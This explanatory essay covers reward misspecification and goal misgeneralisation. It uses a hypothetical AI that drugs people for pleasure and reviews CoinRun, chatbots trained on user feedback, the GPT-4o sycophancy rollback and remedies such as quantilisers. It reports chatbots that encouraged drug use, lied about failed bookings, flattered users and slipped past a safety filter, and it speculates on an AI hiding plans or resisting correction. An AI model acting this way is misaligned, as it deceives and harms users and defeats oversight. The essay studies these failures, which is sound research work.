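The preferences had changed even though the options were the same, as in the experiments that stimulated rats' amygdalas. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect on what a model writes. Three raters, who didn't know which texts the researchers had altered in which direction, agreed that pushing the model towards joy or anger changed its tone accordingly, although the angry texts were mostly garbled profanity.

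Anthropic's researchers say none of this shows that the model feels anything. They also found no sign of a lasting emotional state in its internal activity; the vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant at each point in the text. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) adds that human emotions reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, while Claude's vectors influence its output without doing this.

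For the happiness machine, what the concept covers matters more than whether the model feels happiness. The stories were labelled with the emotion a character felt, so the "happy" vector would probably also respond to a character in a blissful experience machine. The model may well have a separate concept of a life that is going well, which does not apply to that character. An engineer who used the "happy" vector as a happiness score would be repeating Hibbard's design, but with a much better way of detecting happiness.

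### What models choose for themselves

Some researchers have offered models pleasures and something like drugs. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), Keeling, Street and colleagues told models to score as many points as possible, but attached imaginary pains or pleasures to some options. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and two others each gave up points in at least one test once the pain or pleasure was intense enough. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided pain at any intensity, but tended to choose points over pleasure, however intense. These models are now old, and their differences suggest that such choices depend heavily on how developers train a model.

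*AI Wellbeing* (2026), by Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, measures what it calls functional wellbeing, meaning that a model behaves as if some things were good or bad for it. The measures, which include the model's ratings of its own happiness and calmness, agree with each other more closely in larger models. Models rate creative work and kindness highly and insults poorly, and they try to end bad conversations if they can.

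The researchers also searched for inputs that maximise these scores, which they call euphorics. According to Fortune (2026), some are descriptions of sunlight through leaves, the smell of fresh bread and a loved one's hand, and others are optimised images. When given such an image, a model reports more wellbeing, writes more cheerfully and is less likely to end the conversation. Ren takes this as a sign that the measures capture something robust. The measures might also move together because the image makes the model write and act like a happy character. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a critical review of this research, notes that Ren and colleagues take no position on whether models have conscious experiences.

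These experiments show that a system's measured pleasure can be optimised, but they concern only the model's own states. A model might like euphorics and never give a person drugs. If its task were to raise people's pleasure scores, it might give them drugs even if it refused euphorics itself. The model's opinion of heroin is better evidence because it at least concerns people, and giving good advice is part of acting well for a chatbot, but an agent with tools and a numerical target might act differently.

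*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) proposes three tests for claims about a model's states, one of which is whether the state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. The same test makes sense for a model's stated values. If a model advises against heroin in conversation, we should also want to know what it does when it runs a clinic, can order any drug and is told to maximise patients' happiness ratings.

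## What trained systems have done when optimised for human approval

The following experiments test separate steps of the prediction. The video game experiments show what a system learns when two things always occur together in training, and the chatbot experiments show what happens when training rewards a system for pleasing people. None of the models ran a clinic, and none learned a concept of pleasure and then chose to drug people.

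### An agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising them, but during training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

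The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still got past the monsters and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent does badly in a new setting because it competently pursues the wrong goal. In the training levels, getting the coin always coincided with reaching the right-hand end, so an agent that pursued either would have scored equally well. The builders had specified the correct reward, and training optimised it, but the agent learned to head right instead of seeking the coin, so greater skill would only have made it reach the right-hand end sooner.

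*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 new levels. A crude program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it 55.50% of the time, because the coin is often in the way. The trained agent's small lead may come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters and holes, rather than from pursuing the coin. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

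Langosco's agents had two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic scores situations, so it is the nearest thing in the experiment to a learned concept of happiness. Langosco and colleagues compared its scores on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The scores were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

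The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's highest scores were for standing at the wall, so an agent maximising those scores would have stopped there. Instead, all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to go right, so the same training had produced two different proxies.

This is evidence for both sides of the argument about learned concepts. The critic's scores were wrong in the way Yudkowsky would expect. But the actor didn't seek out the situations that the critic scored highest, which fits Turner's view that a trained agent need not maximise anything it has learned to evaluate.

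Other games show how hard it is to guess which proxy an agent will learn. In one, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time, though nothing in its training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

In another game, agents collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Like the agent on the ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge*, they had learned to pursue a means of getting reward as if it were the goal.

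### How much variety the agents needed

The same experiments give some grounds for optimism. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents could find the coin anywhere after training in which its position varied only within the rightmost fifth of the level.

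These levels serve the same purpose as the heroin user whom the labellers marked as not happy, but the number an agent needs depends on the task. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the top right-hand corner, Langosco's agents kept relying on the cheese's position until it could appear anywhere in quite a large region.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests methods that concentrate training on levels where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. It proves that an idealised version prevents goal misgeneralisation. The practical versions did better than training on randomly chosen levels, but agents sometimes still learned the wrong goal.

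Armstrong and colleagues used a different method, in which a person picks the intended goal. Their agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward there. An algorithm then produced two candidate goals, which amounted to getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end, and a picture of success for each. After a person chose the correct picture and the agent trained some more, it got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued both goals without this answer got it in 65.42%. The algorithm is proprietary to Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, so outsiders can't easily check the result.

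CoinRun supports the claim that a system can learn the wrong one of two features that always occur together. It gives less support to the claim that builders can't prevent this, because everybody who works on CoinRun knows that the coin and the wall are the two candidates, and can easily move the coin. The builders of a happiness machine wouldn't know which features to separate, or have an easy way to separate them.

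### Chatbots trained on simulated users

CoinRun agents got low scores on the measure they were trained on. The feared outcome is an AI that scores extremely well on its measure but does badly in every other respect, which Gao and colleagues showed on a small scale with reward models. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for this outcome in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, where the measure is a user's approval.

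The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, and trained it further on feedback from simulated users. A second language model rated each of the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10 as the user would. In each round, the researchers counted the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to produce more conversations like the thumbs-up ones and fewer like the thumbs-down ones, then repeated the process with the new version.

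There were four settings:

- In therapy conversations, users described a temptation such as drink, drugs, gambling, theft or violence, and liked replies that encouraged them to give in to it. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
- In booking conversations, the chatbot's booking tool always failed, and users disliked hearing about it. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk people out of the trip.
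- In political conversations, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views.

Most real people who talk to a therapist about a drug problem don't want encouragement to take more, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, most of whom rated good advice highly. Even when only 2% were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' drug use while giving nearly everybody else proper advice. It identified them from notes on each user's background, which described the gameable ones as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. In another version, with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned even faster.

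One simulated user, a restaurant owner called Pedro, had been off methamphetamine for three days and was struggling to stay awake at work. In one version of the notes about him, he depended on the chatbot and treated its words as absolute truth, and it told him that he needed a small hit to get through the week. In another version, he was willing to examine what his addiction had done to his family, and the chatbot answered the same message by suggesting exercise or meditation.

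Pedro's case looks a lot like the heroin story, but the chatbot recommended methamphetamine because simulated users like Pedro gave high ratings for encouragement, not because of the pleasure the drug gives. The same training, which optimised for users' approval instead of their interests, also produced encouragement to steal.

The advice setting is a closer match to giving people drugs, because the chatbot raised its score by getting users to do something that put them in a good mood. If a user tried smoking, for instance, the simulation gave him a good experience, and he could then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot made users much more likely to go ahead by leaving out the risks. However, the researchers wrote the good mood into the simulation themselves, and they acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic.

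The study also bears on Turner's point that training can't strengthen what an agent never does. The chatbot started out almost entirely well behaved, except in some of the advice conversations, and the method could find new behaviour only through random variation in its replies. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds. Some replies were presumably slightly more indulgent than others, and each round of training started from the most indulgent replies of the last. An agent may not need to find the drug policy all at once if a series of small steps leads to it, each scoring a little higher than the one before.

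### What the safeguards did

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. This made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when it supplied up to 75% of the training data. It did improve the chatbot's results on standard tests, which made the chatbot look safer than it was.

Published tests for flattery and toxic language weren't much use for detecting the harmful chatbots. When the researchers ran these tests, they often found no change from the original model, and they found none at all for the chatbot trained with 2% of its users gameable. A general test is unlikely to include the few users whom such a chatbot treats differently.

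The second safeguard used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out conversations it classified as harmful before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but in the therapy and political settings the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking. In one example, a flight search had failed for a user who wanted to visit Bali but was nervous about the monkeys at the temples. The chatbot didn't mention the failure in its private notes and planned to suggest other dates or destinations that might have fewer monkeys.

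This is a small, real example of a nearest unblocked strategy. The filter screened out the lie but not the reason for it, since users still disliked hearing that the tool had failed. The new behaviour is also harder to spot, because a good travel agent might suggest another destination too. The filter missed it even though the researchers had told it to check for hidden errors.

The researchers also let some of the chatbots reason privately before answering, but this almost never stopped them from giving harmful advice. In an extreme test, thousands of doctors were certain, according to the notes on a user, that methamphetamine would kill him, yet only one of 20 replies advised him against it. The private reasoning nearly always appealed to the user's well-being. We can't conclude that the chatbot believed this, because the reasoning a model writes down may not be what produced its answer,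 and the instructions pressed it very hard to explain its motives. But a builder who checked the reasoning for concern about the user would have found plenty of it.

The study's main weakness is that it involved no real users. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some simulated users want harmful replies, so the results don't show how many such people exist. They argue that a very small minority is enough to produce the behaviour. They found the same pattern with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, but these are all weak by current standards. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This suggests a link but doesn't show that the training was to blame.

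### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A milder case involving real users followed a few months later, with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions.

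OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added another, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. A shorter statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much attention to short-term feedback and describes the resulting answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

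A 2025 *Washington Post* report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, links the update to the therapy experiment. It says OpenAI had used versions of the methods Williams and colleagues tested, steering the chatbot to win approval and personalise its answers.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations. The results looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on a release measured flattery. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable results and released the update, which it now calls the wrong decision.

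The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which version people preferred and how much they used it, and the update had been trained partly on those ratings. A model that has learned to win approval will do well in a test of approval. Similarly, a machine that was built to make people happy and gave them heroin would do well if its builders tested it by asking those people how they felt.

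This case is useful evidence for the prediction because nobody set out to produce the failure. An experienced developer added a reasonable-looking measure of satisfaction to its training, and the model became worse for its users in ways the measure didn't capture. The cause is less certain than it would be in an experiment, however. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and has not published a comparison in which it removed only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

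This episode also ended better than Yudkowsky's story does. OpenAI noticed the problem within days, partly through feedback from users, and put the old model back. Silver and Sutton could reasonably cite this as an example of people's displeasure correcting a badly chosen reward. The correction worked because plenty of people were still willing to complain and the model couldn't stop OpenAI from replacing it.

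### Ratings and effects in controlled studies

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how flattery affected the people who received it and how much they liked it. OpenAI's account doesn't describe the effects on the people its model flattered.

To measure how common flattery is, the researchers gave 11 leading models requests for personal advice and counted how often the answers endorsed what the user had done. On general questions, the models did so 47% more than human advisers. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer in all of these posts, but the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases. The human answers came from Reddit users and advice columnists, so they reflect mostly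 American opinion and aren't a perfect standard, but it is hard to explain a gap this large by that alone.

Two experiments then compared a flattering AI with one more willing to disagree. In the first, 804 people read about a quarrel in which most Reddit readers had blamed the writer. They imagined being the writer and read an AI's reply, which either took their side or agreed with the Reddit readers. In the second, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Everyone then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7. The table compares the answers of people who got the flattering AI with those of the others.

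| What people rated | Imagined quarrel | Their own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the AI's answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| How far they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |

People also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. These effects hardly changed when Cheng and colleagues controlled for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI. The flattering AI may have had these effects because it mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often and was less likely to bring up that person's point of view.

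The final version, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), appeared in *Science* with a third experiment and 2,405 participants in total. It reports an overall gap of 49% between models and people, and that a single conversation with a flattering AI made people less willing to take responsibility and make amends.

Williams and colleagues had to assume that some users reward replies that are bad for them. Cheng's experiments used real participants, who on average gave higher ratings to answers that made them less inclined to apologise. This is much milder than rewarding a chatbot for recommending methamphetamine, but it suggests that a developer who trains on ratings can't avoid the problem just by excluding a small group of vulnerable users.

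The researchers in the two 2025 experiments made one AI flattering and the other not, without optimising either, so the results show which way training on ratings would push an AI but not how far. The harm is also less certain than the ratings. Participants said what they intended to do straight after one conversation, and nobody checked whether they later apologised or whether their friendships suffered. Some of those with a quarrel of their own may have been in the right, in which case the flattering chatbot gave them good advice.

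## Ways to correct the concept or limit its optimisation

Each ban in the heroin story also gave the AI information about what the programmers wanted, but the AI ignored it. Some researchers have looked for ways for an AI to learn a better goal from such information. Others expect the goal to stay wrong and try to limit how hard the AI pursues it.

### Treating a ban as evidence

Armstrong suggested in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* (2017) that an AI could learn from bans much as a network learns from labelled photographs. His example is a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its builders forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and they go on to ban breaking blue, red and mauve-turquoise vases. The robot could instead treat the bans as examples and infer that it should not break vases.

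Armstrong hoped this would also work for bans with much less in common. An AI told not to break vases, vacuum the cat, use bleach on paintings or obey drunk people might infer that it shouldn't imprison small children. He left open whether any set of examples was rich enough for this, and whether the AI might learn to manipulate people instead.

An AI that looked for the rule behind the bans in the heroin story might conclude that it mustn't produce pleasure by acting on the brain with chemicals. It would then reject altering people's brain chemistry, which no ban mentions, and go back to ordinary help. But the bans fit other rules too. They all concern drugs, so the AI might decide that electrodes and experience machines are allowed. All the banned plans were also ones that the programmers saw and disliked, so the AI might learn to hide its plans.

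One reader of Armstrong's proposal was hopeful because neural networks tend to learn the simplest rule that fits their data, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule about white vases. Another replied that this tendency helps only if the unwanted rule is more complicated. When people reward an AI by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of the reward is often the button. Armstrong later commented that he no longer really agreed with his post.

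In 2019 Armstrong described a more careful version, in which the AI also estimates how incomplete its instructions are. In his example, a robot in a grid world has to reach a flag and loses points for every turn it takes. Its builders add a large penalty for running over a baby, so it steers round the baby but crushes some vases. Armstrong wanted the robot to treat the baby as one example of the things that matter. From other examples that people have labelled, the robot might estimate that people value one object in six, at a tenth of the value of a baby.

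Suppose that the robot loses 1 point for each turn and 100 for crushing a baby. It then loses 10 points for crushing an unknown object if people value that object, or about 1.7 on average. The robot will take one extra turn to avoid the object, but not two.

People tend to underestimate how much they have left out, so Armstrong also wanted the robot to learn from their corrections. In his example, the builders first guess that they value one object in twelve. After some accidents they raise this to one in nine and then to one in six, where they stop, although the true figure is one in three. The robot infers from these corrections that their guesses are still too low and raises the figure to one in three. The average penalty for an unknown object is then 3.3 points, enough to justify a detour of three turns.

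In the heroin story, an AI like this would treat the ban on heroin as one example of what people mind. Altering everyone's brain chemistry would disturb many things of unknown value, and the AI would expect to lose 1.7 points for each. But that plan scores 95 and ordinary help scores 10, so the AI would reject the plan only if it expected to disturb more than 50 things. Its decision therefore depends heavily on how it counts them. The same caution makes the AI less useful. The new antidepressant scores only 4 points more than ordinary help, so the AI would refuse to supply it if it expected the drug to disturb even three things.

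### Dai's and Steiner's objections

Wei Dai asked how the AI could discover a mistake that its builders had never suspected. If they give some kind of computation a value of zero, with no uncertainty, when it is actually terrible, it isn't clear what would lead the AI to revise that value. Armstrong admitted that this part of his proposal was underdeveloped.

Dai also asked whether the AI would ever resolve its uncertainty, and Armstrong said it never fully would. Dai thought this could waste a lot of resources, because the AI would keep using them for things that it thinks people might value but that they don't. If people later worked out their values more exactly, they would want to change the AI's goal or switch it off, so it would have a reason to hinder them. Its builders would therefore need some other way to make it accept correction, and its safety would depend mostly on that.

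Armstrong replied that he would accept the loss if the alternative was an AI that single-mindedly maximised the wrong thing. He thinks human values have diminishing returns, so people with vast resources would lose little if an AI wasted some of those resources. This is a reasonable answer to the concern about waste, but it doesn't address the problem of an AI that resists correction.

Charlie Steiner's objection concerns the AI's model of the people who write the bans. To infer what they want, the AI needs a theory of how their wants lead to their words and actions. If it relies on one such theory, it may follow the theory to absurd conclusions. Giving it more theories to choose from doesn't solve this, because the one that predicts people best may be a microscopic description of their brains that doesn't mention wants. If the builders rule that out, the AI will move to the next best predictor,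 which may be no better for inferring what people want. Steiner called this a "nearest unblocked model" problem. A theory can also predict well and still be wrong about wants, as with the theory that an addict simply wants heroin. Steiner thought the AI should judge theories by more than their predictions, but that nobody had yet worked out the other criteria.

### Faces labelled "happy" and "sad"

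Armstrong later worked on concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept sensibly to situations where features that used to occur together no longer do. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) calls the underlying problem model splintering, in which the features or concepts an AI relies on shift as the world changes.

Scientists have revised or split concepts many times. In his AXRP interview, Armstrong says that relativity changed physicists' concept of energy, but the new concept clearly continues the old one. The everyday idea of temperature has at least two successors, a quantity in physics and the feeling of being hot or cold. The idea of happiness might also turn out to have several successors.

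His company, Aligned AI, built a small test of the problem and described it in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. The training images show smiling faces with the word "HAPPY" written across them and unsmiling faces with the word "SAD". A classifier can sort them perfectly by either the expression or the word. Then it gets an unsmiling face marked "HAPPY". An ordinary network might well classify this face as happy because the word is more prominent.

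Suppose an AI's reward is the output of the classifier, and the AI learns to change the text in the images. If the classifier reads the text, the AI can get full reward by writing "HAPPY" on miserable faces. A classifier that goes by expressions isn't automatically right either, since the builders might have wanted a program that reads text. The training images don't show which they wanted, so Aligned AI wants the algorithm to produce both classifiers and ask a person which one to use.

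### How to generate the candidates

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a way to learn several candidate concepts and then choose between them. In its example, every cow in the training pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand. The network has a shared body and several output layers, called heads, each of which labels the pictures separately. Training pushes every head to label the training pictures correctly. It also pushes the heads' labels on new, unlabelled pictures towards statistical independence, so that knowing one head's label doesn't help predict another's. One head may then learn to recognise the animal and another the background. A single labelled picture of a cow in the desert shows which head to keep.

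Making the heads disagree as much as possible wouldn't be enough, because a head that always gave the opposite of another's answer would still rely on the same features.

The unlabelled images also show which differences matter. Armstrong illustrates this with images of one handwritten digit above another, both zeros or both ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit could also be used to tell the two kinds of image apart. If the unlabelled images include a zero above a one, the useful features are "top digit" and "bottom digit". If they include digits whose left and right halves don't match, different features are useful.

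The unlabelled data for a happiness machine would therefore have to include people whose pleasure no longer reflects how the rest of their lives are going. Aligned AI eventually aims to build an algorithm that can detect a conflict in a single new image, or even in one that it only predicts. Unlike the AI in the heroin story, an AI with this ability would detect that pleasure and achievement no longer go together when it first considered heroin, and it would ask about this before giving anyone the drug.

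### What the tests found

In Aligned AI's benchmark, the mix rate is the share of unlabelled images in which the word and the expression conflict. A lower mix rate leaves fewer of these images to learn from. The company's method was 92.5% accurate at a mix rate of 10%, and averaged 90.3% across mix rates from 0 to 30%. Mostly random behaviour can reach 75%, so only accuracy above that level is meaningful.

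One reader pointed out that a simple program could sort the unlabelled images into four groups and build both classifiers from those. Another asked what would stop people from cropping each image into a face and a word. The reply was that cropping would be cheating, because it relies on a person knowing what the features are, and the builders of a happiness machine wouldn't know that.

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) published a version of the company's method in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. It trains the heads to disagree more confidently, but only on the unlabelled examples where they already disagree most. The researchers tested it on pictures of waterbirds and landbirds, most of which show the bird against its usual background. On the hardest combination of bird and background, accuracy was 51.1% with ordinary training and 70.9% with the new method.

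They also tried ACE on measurement tampering, in which an AI makes a bad outcome look good on the sensors. An existing method that looks for traces of tampering did best on both tests. On one, ACE came within one per cent of it without using any measurements from the cases that might have been tampered with. Something similar might help a happiness machine detect wired smiles. It wouldn't help as much with heroin, because the pleasure is real and the measurement is correct.

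ACE requires its user to guess the smallest share of new examples on which the concepts will conflict. When the guess was 50%, ACE did best if the true share was at least 50% and poorly if it was lower. *Unraveling the key components of OOD generalization via diversification* also found that Lee's method and others like it are highly sensitive to the distribution of the data. This is a problem for the happiness machine because the important conflicts are rare.

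Another limitation, which Daniels and colleagues mention, is that the heads may disagree about something irrelevant. In the four-feature example, 15 simple rules fit the training data. If the algorithm offers the programmers only "signs alone" and "felt pleasure alone", they will sensibly choose the second, and the AI will supply heroin under a rule they approved.

### Asking, or satisfying every candidate

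Armstrong regards asking people which interpretation is right as a stopgap for today's systems. He thinks the harder part is getting the right interpretation among the AI's candidates, and that most of the problem is solved once those candidates include both videos of happy people and actual happy people.

Asking people may become difficult. One commenter on his work pointed out that you can print pictures and show them to someone, but a powerful AI's concepts may be too complicated to display. If the AI wanted to know the answer, it could use its own intelligence to work out how to ask. But people would then be relying on its motives, which they had meant to check by having it ask.

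The AI could also try to satisfy all the candidates at once. Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of their scores, which penalises plans that bring any score close to zero. Armstrong and colleagues used a simple average for the CoinRun agent that pursued both the coin and the right-hand wall.

For the person with four goods and 100 units of resources, the logarithms work very well if the AI's candidates include all four goods. The sum of the logarithms of pleasure, friendship, achievement and health is highest when she has 5 units of each, which is also the best possible outcome for her. But if friendship isn't among the candidates, the AI gives her about 5.8 units of each of the other three and no friendship.

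An AI that tries to satisfy every candidate concept wastes resources on the wrong ones. For example, if it were unsure whether its builders wanted happy people or videos of happy people, it would produce large numbers of both.

### Whether anything can count as a new feature

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong for AXRP, objected that the world constantly produces new situations. The record of Bitcoin transactions, for example, reaches a new length almost every day. Someone who has always wanted more money in his bank account might go on wanting it, or might start wanting less once the record reaches a certain length. His behaviour so far fits both interpretations. An AI can't satisfy both, because after that point whatever is good on one is bad on the other.

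Armstrong agreed that concepts splinter constantly and that the number of possible interpretations is huge. He said an AI should ignore the possibility that a value suddenly reverses unless there is evidence for it, such as the person saying he plans to cash out. None of our other values reverse for no reason, and people say they wouldn't want them to. He also argued that strange interpretations tend to cancel out, because for every one in which a value reverses, there is another in which it doubles.

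Filan replied that wanting something and wanting its opposite average out to wanting nothing, so the AI must already consider some interpretations more likely than others. Armstrong compared this to the problem of induction, the question of why we expect the future to resemble the past. Scientists manage without a complete answer by preferring simpler theories.

This reply works well enough for Bitcoin, but heroin is a harder case. Filan contrasted the Bitcoin record with a change that switched off everybody's consciousness, which would obviously matter. We can tell the two apart because we already know what people care about. Whether pleasure comes from a chemical is a new feature that matters a great deal for heroin and much less for an antidepressant, and an AI can't work out which case it is in from a general preference for simple interpretations.

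Armstrong hopes a formula can rule out some bad interpretations by how little of the world they affect. An AI that takes over the measurement of its reward affects only a small part of the world, whereas achieving the real goal usually affects much more. He put the chance that a formula could define this difference clearly enough at about 40%. The formula would be most useful against reward tampering. It might also exclude electrodes, which change a small part of a person's brain and leave the rest of their life as it was, but it might exclude painkillers for the same reason.

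### Reading a goal in the light of its origins

A goal also carries information about the situations its designers had in mind. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this in a method they proposed in 2017, called inverse reward design. The AI assumes that its designers chose the stated goal because it would lead to good behaviour in those situations, and asks which true goals would have made it a sensible choice. By Bayes' rule,

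*P(true goal | stated goal) ∝ P(stated goal | true goal) × P(true goal)*

where the first term on the right is large if pursuing the stated goal in the designers' situations would also serve the true goal well.

"Inverse Reward Design" describes a designer who has grass and dirt in mind and gives a robot a goal that doesn't mention lava. A robot that takes the goal literally may drive straight across any lava it meets. A robot that uses inverse reward design works out that the designer would have stated the same goal whether lava was harmless or disastrous, so if it is also cautious, it goes round.

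Suppose the happiness machine's designers were thinking of situations involving jokes, weddings and back pain when they told it to maximise pleasure. A designer who wanted people to have good lives overall might have given it the same goal, because much the same actions would serve both aims in those situations. So the machine shouldn't treat the instruction as evidence that heroin is acceptable.

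The machine still needs to be cautious. Suppose it assigns a 90% probability to its designers wanting only pleasure and 10% to their wanting good lives, and heroin scores 90 on the first goal and −200 on the second. Heroin's expected score is 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 200 = 61, compared with 10 for ordinary help, so a machine that maximised the expected score would still supply heroin. A machine that judged each plan by its worst plausible score would choose ordinary help, but it would also reject the new antidepressant if any plausible goal counted chemical changes of mood as bad.

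Like the logarithms, this method works only if the true goal is among those the machine considers. The machine could also misjudge what its designers were thinking of. They had certainly heard of heroin, so it might take their failure to mention the drug as permission. If they then banned heroin but not electrodes, it might conclude that they did not object to electrodes.

### Permitting only what resembles approved examples

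Builders can give the AI a list of permitted actions instead of a list of banned ones, so that anything they forget to list is forbidden. A dispensing machine that may supply only six named medicines won't supply heroin, even if nobody thought to ban it, but it also won't supply a better medicine invented later. An AI with more varied powers might still combine permitted actions in ways its builders never intended. For example, if it may order hospital supplies, pay nurses and arrange home visits, it can deliver morphine to people who aren't in pain.

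Nobody can list every acceptable way to make a person happy, so Yudkowsky suggests conservative concepts, which draw a narrow boundary around approved examples. His example is an AI that makes burritos. If its builders show it a burrito poisoned with botulinum and label that burrito as bad, the AI may not learn to avoid ricin, and if they add an example with ricin, it may not learn to avoid radioactive iodine. With a conservative concept, it would make only burritos very similar to the approved ones, which contained no poison.

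A poisoned burrito looks like any other, so the AI would have to compare how things are made and what they contain. For the same reason, a conservative concept of happiness would have to cover the causes of a person's pleasure as well as her facial expression.

In the four-feature example, the most conservative rule requires all four features, so it rejects wired smiles, heroin and the experience machine even if the builders never thought of them. But it also rejects somebody enjoying a real success without smiling. Real examples share far more than four features, many of them irrelevant, and a sufficiently conservative AI would require those too. If every approved example dates from before 2026, it won't make anybody happy in 2027.

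So the AI needs to know which similarities matter, and heroin is again a difficult case. The approved examples might include giving morphine to a patient after an operation, and giving heroin to a healthy person is chemically very similar. The important difference is what heroin does to the rest of that person's life, which the AI might not compare.

One commenter felt hopeless about getting an AI to extend a concept as people intend. The same discussion included a suggestion that the AI should keep several ideas of what a burrito is and make whatever is most likely to be one, instead of the most burrito-like thing possible. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that this was the same as using a conservative concept. In the case of happiness, the most happy-looking life might be one of constant ecstasy, while the life most likely to count as happy would probably be pleasant and fairly ordinary. An AI that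 aimed for the ordinary life would seldom improve on what people already do for each other.

### Quantilisers

All these methods try to give the AI a better goal. Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed in 2016 that the AI keep an imperfect goal but search less hard for the best way to achieve it. Her quantiliser starts from a reference policy, such as the plans that ordinary helpers would make. It ranks those plans by score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one at random, with probability proportional to how often the reference policy would choose it.

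Suppose helpers would make each of 10,000 plans equally often. One plan, to supply heroin, scores 90. The other plans' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 20.

| How the AI chooses | Average score of the other plans it might choose | Chance of heroin |
|---|---|---|
| Any plan at random | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| From the top 10% | 19 | 1 in 1,000 |
| From the top 1% | 19.9 | 1 in 100 |
| The highest-scoring plan | None | Certain |

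Choosing from the top tenth gives most of the available improvement. Narrowing the choice to the top hundredth adds less than a point and makes heroin ten times as likely to be chosen.

A quantiliser makes no plan more than 1/*q* times as likely as the reference policy does. So the harm it does on average is at most 1/*q* times the reference policy's average. Unlike a list of bans, this limit covers every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of.

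But the guarantee depends on how safe the reference policy is, and it covers only one decision at a time. An AI that chose from the top tenth 1,000 times would have about a 63% chance of supplying heroin at least once. Best-of-*n* sampling has the same guarantee with *q* equal to 1/*n*, because drawing *n* plans makes each plan at most *n* times as likely to appear, so the guarantee is weak when *n* is in the tens of thousands.

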